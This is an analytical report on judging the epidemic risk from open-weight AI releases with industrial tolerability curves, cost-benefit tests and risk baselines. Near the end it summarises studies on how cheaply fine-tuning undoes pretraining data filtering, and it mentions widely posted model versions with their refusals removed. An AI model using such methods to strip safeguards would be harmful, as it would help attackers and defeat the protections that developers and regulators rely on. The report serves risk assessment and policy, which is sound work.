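| 10 million | 0.017% a year | 0.4 | 3.1 |

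The AI case now passes at 100,000 deaths but exceeds the line by a factor of about three at 1 million. It is above the line from about 180,000 deaths to about 41 million, by a factor of four at the worst point. The present-day case passes everywhere, but it is not broadly acceptable. HSE's withdrawn guidance set the boundary for broadly acceptable risk a hundred times lower than the line, which here would be 17/N. At 1 million deaths, the present-day case is 44 times above that boundary.

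This line does distinguish between the two cases, and its verdict holds under some changes to the inputs. The eleven reviewers of Righetti's model gave a median of 0.6 per cent a year for the AI case, which is 1.8 times the limit at 1 million deaths. With the power law, the AI case passes at 1 million deaths but is about twice the limit at 10 million and six times at 100 million. The release fails with either curve, but at different epidemic sizes.

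The comparison is not very sensitive to the number of sites. *Upper Tier vs Lower Tier COMAH Sites*, a page on the safety website HSE Blog, puts the current number of sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations at around 950, though this is not an official count. That number would lower the line to about 1,100/N. The AI case would still pass at 100,000 deaths, but only just, and the present-day case would still pass everywhere.

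The assumption that every site is at its limit matters much more, and it is plainly too generous. If all 1,400 sites were at the limit, Britain would have an accident killing 50 or more people about every three and a half years. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, the country's best-known chemical disaster, killed 28. If the average site were at a tenth of its limit, the line would be 170/N. The AI case would then be about six times the line at 100,000 deaths, and even the present-day case would be four times the line at 1 million.

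The slope has an even larger effect. A line with a slope of 2 through the same British anchor, multiplied by the same 1,400 for sites and 120 for Britains, is 84,000/N². The AI case is about 1,200 times the line at 100,000 deaths and more than 60,000 times the line at 1 million.

Regulators who prefer a limit on expected deaths can scale it up in the same way. HSE's limit of 0.075 deaths a year for each site becomes 12,600 a year for the world. The AI case, at 28,000 expected deaths a year, is about twice that, and the present-day case is well within it. But HSE's figure counts accidents only up to 1,000 deaths. If the British line extended to 100 million deaths, the scaled limit would be about 32,000, and the AI case would pass. It can pass this test and fail the F-N test because the limit on expected deaths combines the allowances for accidents of every size. A lone attacker's epidemic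 can therefore use the allowance for accidents with ten or 1,000 deaths.

The scaled line therefore rests on a fairly loose analogy. The 1991 transport committee was unsure how far to rely even on its own scaled-up limit. The line used here also allows one AI model as much risk as British rules would allow the world's entire chemical industry. Because that allowance is so large, exceeding it is a serious objection to a release, but staying within it does little to show that the risk is tolerable.

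### A limit based on natural epidemics

The third approach compares the release with natural epidemics instead of chemical plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the risk a reactor poses to its neighbours to 0.1 per cent of the comparable risks they already face. An equivalent limit for a release would cap the deaths it adds at 0.1 per cent of those expected from natural epidemics. HSE considers comparison with natural disasters a useful feature of F-N curves, though it doesn't derive its limit from such comparisons.

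The background figure comes from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, which simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year. Each simulation drew the properties of outbreaks from ranges based on past ones and modelled their spread around the world. The average was 2.5 million deaths a year from new influenza viruses and coronaviruses, plus 26,000 from Ebola and similar fevers. The simulations left out deliberate and accidental releases of pathogens. This suits the comparison, because if the background included attacks, developers would get a larger allowance as attacks became more common.

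The limit is then about 2,500 deaths a year. The release adds 24,000, the difference between the two cases, so it exceeds the limit almost tenfold. *Pandemic risk* estimates a lower background of about 720,000 expected deaths a year from influenza pandemics alone. With that background, the limit is 720 deaths a year and the release exceeds it by a factor of 33.

The same 0.1 per cent can also be applied separately at each death toll, which turns the natural epidemic curve into a criterion line.

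| Deaths (N) | Natural epidemics | 0.1% of that | Added by the release | Added ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% a year | 0.0063% | 0.45% | 71 |
| 10 million | 4.2% a year | 0.0042% | 0.045% | 11 |
| 100 million | 0.6% a year | 0.0006% | 0.00045% | 0.75 |

The release stays within the limit at 100 million deaths only because the lognormal distribution has so few epidemics of that size. With the power law, it would be 15 times over the limit there.

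An advantage of this rule is that the background figure covers the same kind of harm that the release could cause. But the figure is very uncertain. In the respiratory simulations, the 1.4 per cent of events that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 per cent of all deaths. Madhav and colleagues say that the outcome of a truly massive pandemic could be much better than their model assumes if governments took drastic measures to stop it, or much worse if society collapsed.

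The Commission chose 0.1 per cent on the grounds that so small an addition would not trouble a reactor's neighbours. That reasoning is also hard to apply here, because people may well worry more about a deliberate epidemic than a natural one, and 2,500 deaths a year is not a small number. The rule also becomes stricter as natural epidemics become less deadly. If better vaccines halved the background, a release would have to be twice as safe to pass, even though the world could more easily bear the risk.

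### How many capable people each limit allows

A regulator can also run the calculation backwards to see how many people could be capable of an attack before a limit is exceeded. In the AI case, Righetti's central values give 1.1 million capable people and 0.056 attacks a year. That is about 0.05 attacks a year for each million capable people. As one attack in five becomes an epidemic, each million capable people cause about 0.01 epidemics a year. For K capable people,

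$$F(N) = K \times 10^{-8} \times P(D \ge N)$$

For a line with a slope of 1, the binding point is at about 3.2 million deaths, where P(D ≥ N) is 0.2. Multiplying N by this probability gives 650,000, so the largest permitted K is

$$K = \frac{C}{10^{-8} \times 650{,}000} = \frac{C}{0.0065}$$

| Limit | Capable people allowed worldwide |
|---|---|
| British line, 0.01/N | 1 or 2 |
| Australian line for existing dams | 1,000 |
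| Scaled British line, 1,700/N | 260,000 |
| 0.1% of 2.5 million background deaths | 94,000 more than at present |
| 0.1% of 720,000 background deaths | 27,000 more than at present |

In Righetti's simulations, the median number of capable people is 89,000 at present and 981,000 in the AI case. The six subject experts who reviewed the simulation model expected a much smaller increase, from 75,000 to 350,000. Their AI figure is only slightly above what the scaled line allows, so if they are right, a modest reduction in the AI model's capabilities might be enough to meet it.

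These allowances depend on who the capable people are. Righetti puts the chance that a biology PhD attempts an attack at 0.3 per million a year, against an average of 0.05. If the release helped only PhDs, the scaled line would allow about 44,000 capable people instead of 260,000. If everyone were ten times as likely to try as Righetti assumes, every allowance would be a tenth as large.

The scaled line can be expressed as the result of a laboratory trial. It allows one attack about every 76 years, compared with one every 126 years on Righetti's central values for the present. If the model helps only science and engineering graduates, and they are no more inclined to attack than before, the share of them who could make a virus could rise from 1 per cent to about 4.3 per cent before the risk reaches the line. If they also became twice as likely to try, as Righetti assumes, the share could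 rise only to about 2.2 per cent. Both figures are below Righetti's own threshold of 11 per cent.

By the standard formula, a trial would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 1 per cent and 4.3 per cent. The largest public trial, by Hong and colleagues, had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other. A developer could run a trial of that size, find no significant uplift, and still not know whether the model was over the line.

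### Median, mean or a high percentile

All the verdicts so far use Righetti's median frequencies. The uncertainty in those frequencies is skewed, so multiplying or adding the medians gives unreliable results.

Take two independent quantities, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 30. Both medians are 2, which multiply to 4. But the nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 30, 30, 60, 60 and 900, and their median is 30. Averages of independent quantities do multiply. Both averages here are 11, and the average of the nine products is 121. (Medians multiply exactly in some special cases, including when all the quantities are independent and lognormal.)

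Adding medians causes a similar problem. In Righetti's present-day estimates, the median yearly chance of an attack is 0.35 per cent for PhDs, 0.1 per cent for graduates and 0.05 per cent for everyone else. These add up to 0.5 per cent, but Righetti's median for the three groups together is 1 per cent. The combined median is higher because any of the three groups could be much more dangerous than its own median indicates.

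The figure of 28,000 expected deaths also multiplies a median frequency by an average death toll. Righetti's simulations gave a median of 14,000. Using averages for both inputs gives about 70,000 deaths with the release (a frequency of 2.6 per cent times 2.7 million deaths) and about 9,000 in the present-day case. By this calculation, the release adds about 60,000 deaths a year, which is 24 times the limit based on Madhav and colleagues' background, rather than ten times.

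The next table compares several versions of the curve with the scaled line, 1,700/N, to show how much the choice affects the F-N test. The "worst point" is the death toll at which the curve is highest relative to the line.

| Frequency used | Yearly chance of an epidemic | F(1 million) ÷ limit | Worst point ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case, 5th percentile | 0.02% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Present-day case, median | 0.15% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
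| Present-day case, mean | 0.35% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Present-day case, 95th percentile | 1.4% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| AI case, 5th percentile | 0.15% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| AI case, median | 1.05% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| AI case, mean | 2.6% | 7.6 | 10 |
| AI case, 95th percentile | 12.75% | 38 | 49 |

The AI case falls well within the tolerability limit or exceeds it by a factor of 49, depending on the percentile used. Its 5th percentile equals the median for the present-day case, so Righetti's range includes the possibility that the AI would make little difference.

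The median is the weakest basis for a decision, because it would stay at 1.05 per cent even if the worst half of the possibilities were ten times worse. A regulator who used it would ignore the scenarios that an F-N line is supposed to guard against.

Judging by the 95th percentile is more cautious, but it would also put the present-day case over the tolerability line by a factor of five. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of all six inputs would be far too cautious. The inputs are very unlikely to all be that bad at once, so the product would be far beyond the 95th percentile of the total.

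Established practice mostly favours an estimate close to the mean. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in NRC (1999) that its safety goals allow for uncertainty implicitly, because they apply to the mean of the probability distribution. British planning practice differs slightly. According to O'Donnell, a site's operator may aim for a best estimate of its risk, but land-use planning assessments generally use a "cautious best estimate", because the resulting controls will be in place for some time. That reasoning applies more strongly to published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

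The mean is already fairly cautious when uncertainty is this wide, and in the AI case it is at about the 75th percentile. It is also the only one of these measures that gives the correct expected number of deaths when multiplied by the average toll, so it seems the best basis for the main verdict, with the percentile curves drawn beside it.

Its weakness is that it depends on how wide the assessor makes the range. If an assessor kept Righetti's median but made the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile ten times wider, the mean would rise from 2.6 to about 8.6 per cent. This is partly appropriate, since a developer who knows less about a model's dangers should find it harder to get approval. But a hostile assessor could fail almost any release by claiming enough uncertainty, and an overconfident one could pass it by making the range too narrow.

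A regulator could instead ask how likely it is that the true frequency is over the line. The scaled line allows an epidemic frequency of about 0.26 per cent a year. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is roughly an 85 per cent chance that the frequency exceeds this in the AI case, and about a one in three chance in the present-day case. These figures are easier to explain than a choice of percentile, but they don't show how far over the line the risk might be, and someone would still have to decide what chance of exceeding it is too high.

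## Permanent release, repeated releases and the choice of baseline

A single yearly accident frequency describes a chemical plant reasonably well, because the owner can respond if the danger grows. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers can't shut down the systems that other people build with published or leaked weights. A regulator who approves an open release therefore approves it for every later year.

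### A risk that changes after release

The yearly frequency has to become a hazard, λ(t), which is the rate of events per year at time t after the release. The probability of at least one event in the first T years is then

$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral is the expected number of events. If the hazard stays at 1 per cent a year for ten years, the integral is 0.1 and the probability is about 9.5 per cent. (It is slightly below 10 per cent because some decades would have more than one event.)

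The hazard could rise as people find better ways to fine-tune the model, connect it to other software or run it on cheaper machines. The need for expensive hardware is unlikely to stop attackers for long. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

The hazard could also fall, for instance if more companies screened orders for synthetic DNA or governments detected outbreaks sooner. Attackers may switch to newer models, in which case the old release stops adding to the hazard, although the hazard remains.

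The next table starts from a hazard of 1 per cent a year and shows the chance of at least one event.

| Hazard after release | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every five years | 5% | 7% |
| Stays the same | 9.5% | 18% |
| Doubles every five years | 19% | 66% |

An F-N line limits annual frequency, so a regulator has to decide which year to test. Scaled up to the world, the British line would put the tolerable frequency of an epidemic at about 0.26 per cent a year. A release with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year would pass on the day of publication, but if the hazard doubled every five years, it would cross the line in less than two years.

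The most cautious rule is to test the highest hazard forecast for any year against the tolerability curve. A regulator could instead limit the average hazard over, say, ten years, which would allow a dangerous first year if defences were likely to catch up. Either rule needs a forecast of how misuse and defences will develop. Regulators of industrial plants mostly don't need one, because they can inspect again next year.

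### If someone else would publish similar weights

Developers often argue that a release matters little if somebody else would soon publish an equally capable model. If somebody else would, the release adds risk only until that other model appears.

In Righetti's median estimates, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, this adds about 24,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that one release causes the whole increase, and that other developers would have published equivalent weights after a certain time.

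| Time until equivalent weights appear | Chance that the release causes an epidemic | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.45% | 12,000 |
| Two years | 1.8% | 48,000 |
| Ten years | 8.6% | 240,000 |

A six-month gap therefore removes most of the risk that a permanent increase would bring. The remaining risk, 12,000 deaths, is still almost five times the yearly limit of 2,500 based on natural epidemics.

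Shortening the gap does not change the result of an ordinary F-N test, because the added frequency is 0.9 per cent a year for as long as the gap lasts. To give the developer credit for a short gap, a regulator would have to average the added risk over a period longer than the gap. Six months at 0.9 per cent a year averages 0.45 per cent a year over one year and about 0.23 per cent over two. If the release could use the whole scaled British allowance of 0.26 per cent, it would fail when the risk is averaged over one year and pass when it is averaged over two.

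### How far open models trail closed ones

The length of the gap depends on who publishes the weights. If a developer published the weights of the best closed model, that model would lead other open models by the full gap between the closed and open frontiers. Most recent estimates of that gap are between two and ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching an open-weight model's score on a general index and the open-weight model's release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on a different index.

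Government testers have reported somewhat longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open model, released in June, had about the same overall ability as a closed model from the previous December. CAISI had earlier found that another open model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

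For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later estimated the gap at six to seven months. The gap can widen again when closed models improve suddenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, and in July AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the newest open model significantly less capable than the latest closed ones.

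Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

None of these figures measures the gap in biology, and AISI warns against inferring anything about other fields from its cyber results. The closest evidence is the 2025 comparison of laboratory troubleshooting scores that Zhang reports, but the models compared are now old, and a difference in scores can't be converted into a gap in months.

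Six months is therefore a plausible gap between closed and open models in general ability, while a two-year gap belongs to an earlier period. Stability AI, a developer of open models, told the US government that open developers had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, for which this evidence was collected, suggested using closed models as an early warning of what open ones would do "within months or years". A two-year gap could return if most developers of open models held back their releases at the same time.

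A developer may have no lead over existing open models. When Amazon published Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. Judged by that index alone, withholding Ergo would not have denied attackers any new level of ability. This argument would not apply to a model that was weaker overall but better at biology.

Closed models are a poor substitute for open ones in this comparison because attackers can't use them as freely. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, even with its safeguards in place. An open model can therefore add more risk than a closed model released six months earlier did, even if it is no more capable.

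### Why a short gap can still matter

The claim that someone else will publish is itself uncertain. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that equivalent weights appear after six months and a 20 per cent chance that nobody publishes them for ten years. The average gap is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.4 \text{ years}$$

That is nearly five times the most likely gap, and most of it comes from the possibility that the developer was wrong about its competitors. The developer's decision can also influence what competitors do. They can build on published weights, so a release may speed up their next models. Holding back may make it easier for others to do the same.

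Defenders also use the gap to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which those with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An early release shortens this window, so the months of extra exposure come when defences are weakest.

If the same thing happens with every generation of models, the added risk never ends. Suppose the hazard from the best open model doubles every year, and one developer always publishes six months before anyone else would. The hazard is then always about 41 per cent higher than it would have been, because it grows by a factor of √2 in six months. The developer can still truthfully say that each release came only six months early.

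### Two models that each add nothing

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* distinguishes absolute risk (the total amount) from marginal risk (the difference from some baseline). According to the paper, marginal risk is generally easier to measure, but NTIA calls quantifying the marginal risks of open models "extremely difficult".

The marginal risk of a model depends on what else is already available. For example, two equivalent models, A and B, might each be enough to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. Having both available would be no worse than having one, because an attacker could get the same help from either.

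| Models available | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15% |
| A only | 1.05% |
| B only | 1.05% |
| Both | 1.05% |

Once either A or B is public, releasing the other adds no risk. Each developer can correctly report zero marginal risk given the other's model, although the two together have raised the chance of an epidemic sevenfold. A rule based on marginal risk would also reward waiting, because it would hold whoever publishes first responsible for the full 0.9 percentage points and let everyone after that publish freely.

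The opposite problem arises if two models are dangerous only in combination, for instance because one is good at planning experiments and the other at correcting failed ones. Removing either would remove the whole danger, so each has a marginal risk of 0.9 points, and together they add up to twice the true increase.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal-risk reasoning as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its analogy is a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each month. Few people would excuse that laboratory just because others were equally careless. The analogy works better for models that differ in what they can do or whom they reach than for equivalent ones. Each laboratory is a separate source of accidents, so closing one makes the world safer, but withdrawing one of two equivalent models, if that were possible,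 would not.

The discussion under *marginal risk is bs* also covers whether one developer's marginal risk must be a sizeable share of the total when there are only three to ten frontier developers. One reply supposes three developers who are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 per cent with all three and 96 per cent with two, so the third adds only 3.2 points. When the risks are independent, the third developer's share is this small only if each risk is very high. With three independent risks of 1 per cent each, the total is 2.97 per cent and the third adds 0.98 points, almost a third. At the frequencies Righetti estimates, marginal risk is small mainly when the models are substitutes.

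### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic starts at 0.15 per cent, and each new model is slightly more capable than the last and adds 0.04 percentage points. The choice of baseline then determines whether anyone notices the total increase.

| Release | Added to the previous level | Added since the start | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 points | 0.04 points | 0.19% |
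| Second | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | 0.23% |
| Third | 0.04 points | 0.12 points | 0.27% |
| Tenth | 0.04 points | 0.40 points | 0.55% |

If a regulator let each release raise the previous level by at most 0.05 points, all ten would pass. The total would exceed the scaled British allowance at the third release and be more than twice it by the tenth. With a fixed baseline, the regulator would compare the level after the third release with the level before the first, and would refuse the third model.

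The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, calls this gradual increase "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), and adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. Tse and colleagues likewise warn that small increases compound across releases that each look acceptable. Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only 2023 technology, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use.

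Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite GAMAB, a European transport rule under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rule is safer for trains than it would be for models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new model adds to the earlier ones, which remain available. Ziosi and colleagues say that most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline, and they treat the build-up of risk across many AI developers as an unsolved problem.

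The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed baselines could handicap developers whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers could not sustain them without industry-wide or international standards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If new laboratory equipment made attacks easier, a developer comparing a model with the world of 2023 might wrongly attribute the added danger to the model.

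This reply is convincing when an equivalent model is already public. Suppose a developer that ignores the limit publishes weights that raise the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.05 per cent. Under a fixed baseline, every careful developer with a similar model must withhold it. The public loses the benefits of those models, and the chance of an epidemic stays the same. The reply is much weaker when a competitor's release is only expected, since each developer could then cite the others' plans as a reason to release first.

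In mid-2025, most large developers used some form of moving baseline, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with tools that were already available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure risk before safeguards, but could reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards after a competitor's release, provided it rigorously confirmed that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledged the change, and kept stronger safeguards than the competitor. These conditions make creep less likely for a closed model. A developer of open weights could hardly meet the last condition, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

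### Sharing one limit among many releases

A regulator could avoid choosing between baselines by assessing all open-weight models together, much as HSE combines the chemical units that one company controls at a single location. The regulator would compare a single F-N curve, covering all the models in circulation, with a single tolerability line. This would count the risk from two equivalent models only once and include the full risk added by ten small increases.

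Joint assessment shows whether the total risk is tolerable, but not whose model to refuse. If the total is already above the limit, refusing the next release won't bring it down. The limit would then work more as a trigger for further study, like Britain's "national scrutiny level" for dangerous cargo.

A regulator could divide the joint risk among developers by averaging what each model adds across every possible order of release. Economists call this average the Shapley value. Whichever of the two equivalent models comes first adds 0.9 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 0.45 points. Unlike marginal risks, these shares always sum to the joint risk. But when the first developer applies, the regulator doesn't know whether a second model will follow, and by the time it can halve the first developer's share, the weights are already public.

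The alternative is to set a budget in advance. The scaled British allowance of 0.26 per cent leaves 0.11 percentage points above the present-day level, so ten developers with equal shares could each add 0.011 points a year. No developer could use the whole allowance alone, and ten releases that each passed could not exceed the total, provided their risks simply add up. Models whose combined risk was greater than the sum of their separate risks could still break the limit. Equal shares would waste some of the allowance on developers with nothing to publish, so the regulator might let developers sell their shares or base the shares on expected benefits.

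Such a budget is much tighter than one for factories because releases are permanent. When a chemical plant closes, its share of the risk becomes available for another plant. Published weights keep using their share every year, so the first few releases could exhaust the budget permanently. Part of it would become available again only if the hazard from old models fell, for instance through better defences. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle under which a risk may be acceptable if equal or greater reductions have been achieved elsewhere. Under that principle, a developer might earn a larger share by paying for DNA screening, provided the screening was in place before the release and would last as long as the weights.

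A budget also constrains only the developers it covers. If others use up the allowance, careful developers have none left, which is the same unfairness critics see in a fixed baseline.

It therefore seems best for a regulator to track two figures. The total risk from open models, measured from a fixed date, would show whether the world was still within the limit. The risk that one release adds would show how much blocking it could prevent. If the total were too high but a new model added almost nothing, governments would do better to strengthen defences than to block the model. If each model added a little, the regulator could stop at the third release in the table instead of approving all ten.

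## Counting benefits and reducing risk further

An F-N line limits how often accidents may kill people, but it doesn't account for the benefits of the activity. A model that speeds up vaccine research and one that only writes advertisements would both pass or both fail if their F-N curves were identical.

Major-hazard regulation accounts for benefits through the tolerable region, which exists only because people want what hazardous activities provide. HSE's examples of these benefits are jobs, lower production costs, convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water. Inside that region, an operator must still reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

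### The cost test

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the association of British pipeline operators, gives the test as a formula. An operator may leave out a measure only if

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

The benefit is mainly the number of deaths averted multiplied by a value for preventing one death. HSE took this value from the appraisal of road schemes. By 2008 it had risen from £1 million to £1.65 million.

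HSE has no fixed formula for the disproportion factor. As a rule of thumb, its inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. An operator near the tolerability limit must therefore pay more for the same reduction in risk than one far below it. According to HSE's withdrawn guidance, the cost test doesn't apply above the limit, and the operator has to reduce the risk almost regardless of expense.

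Suppose the owner of the invented chemical site could halve the frequency of the toxic cloud for 20 years. The cloud causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, so this would save 0.1 lives, worth £165,000. The owner would have to spend up to £330,000 if the factor were 2, and up to £1.65 million if it were 10. (This ignores discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits.)

The open-weight release in the worked comparison was over the scaled British line. Its developer would first have to cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.05 to about 0.26 per cent, almost regardless of cost. The release would still add about 3,000 expected deaths a year to the present-day case. Cutting those deaths by a further 1 per cent would save 30 lives a year, worth about £50 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £500 million a year on that reduction. If the death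 estimate were a hundred times too high and the factor were only 2, the developer would have to spend at most £1 million a year.

On these figures, few measures would be too expensive for a large developer. It is harder to tell whether they work.

### Filtering the training data

Removing documents on dangerous subjects before training is probably the cheapest measure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some without material related to biological threats. A program searched every document for listed terms and passed those it flagged to a small language model, which classified their content. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total. Even with the second step, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed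 for training. The models trained on filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of undoing such filtering in protein language models at less than $100.

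Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

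Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book, undid the effect of filtering. When the researchers also interrupted training at intervals to push the model away from medical text, undoing the combined effect took twenty times as many tokens.

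| Study | Material removed | Largest model | Fine-tuning needed to undo it | Cost in other performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens | None observed |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47–79 of computing | Almost none |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Medical text | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Worse at biology |
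| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medical text | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | Slightly worse again at biology |

The token counts differ so much partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once a model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues asked models biology questions. All of these models are far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

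The loss in biology matters because biology is the field closest to the knowledge a developer would want to remove. More precise filtering can reduce this loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, with less loss in biology. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, and filtering became more effective as models grew.

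An attacker may not need to fine-tune. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Yet *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal activity could predict how virulent a virus was about as well as a model trained without filtering.

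The attacker's main expense may be data rather than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless set of biology documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though most viral protein sequences are already public. This makes filtering a better safeguard than training a model to refuse, because an attacker needs dangerous data to restore missing knowledge but not to remove refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have already posted thousands of versions of open models with the refusals removed.

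Filtering would therefore pass the cost test even if it stopped only a few attackers. One per cent of a $500 million training run would be $5 million, paid once. HSE might not need the calculation, because it expects operators to follow established good practice regardless of the cost-benefit figures. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already do some basic filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who publicly mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked, so there is no agreed standard to enforce yet.

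### Staged access and DNA screening

Staged access is harder to assess, because its main drawback is the benefits the public misses while it waits. Take the release that adds 3,000 expected deaths a year. Restricting its weights to vetted users for six months would avoid about 1,500 deaths, provided that no copy leaked and nobody else published an equivalent model. Avoiding those deaths is worth about £2.5 billion. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to wait unless the public would miss benefits worth more than £25 billion.

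Unless defences had improved or testing had lowered the risk estimate, the same calculation would give the same answer six months later, and the developer could never publish. The ALARP test is meant for measures that make an activity safer while it continues, and it works badly when the measure is to not start the activity.

Vetted access could also continue indefinitely for part of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe an experimental training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small share of the parameters. A developer could delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for approved biologists, who would lose nothing. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated the method only at small scale.

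DNA screening would make it harder for an attacker to obtain materials, whichever model helped plan the attack. It would therefore also reduce the risk from weights that are already public, which neither filtering nor staged access can do. At the scaled British limit, lone attackers would cause about 7,000 expected deaths a year. If screening prevented a tenth of these, it would be worth more than £1 billion a year before applying any disproportion factor.

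The "tenth" is only an assumption. The forecasters who expected a large reduction in risk were judging screening and closed weights together, and Tse and colleagues recommend mandatory screening by DNA suppliers without estimating its cost. A developer also can't make suppliers screen their orders. HSE usually places responsibility for a safety measure on whoever creates the risk or can do something about it. Here that would include suppliers and governments, though a developer could help to pay.

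### What open weights are good for

Tse and colleagues group the benefits under outside scrutiny, AI research, wider adoption, and less concentrated power. Independent testers can check a developer's claims and attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use. Some safety research requires access to a model's parameters. Security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own machines, and a hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company. Small firms and poorer countries can build on a capable model without depending on its developer.

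Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they turned to related fields. One study estimated that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's output. Another projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2 per cent to national output in the long run. The number of open generative-AI projects on the software site GitHub nearly doubled in 2024 to about 150,000, which shows developers' interest but doesn't measure the projects' value.

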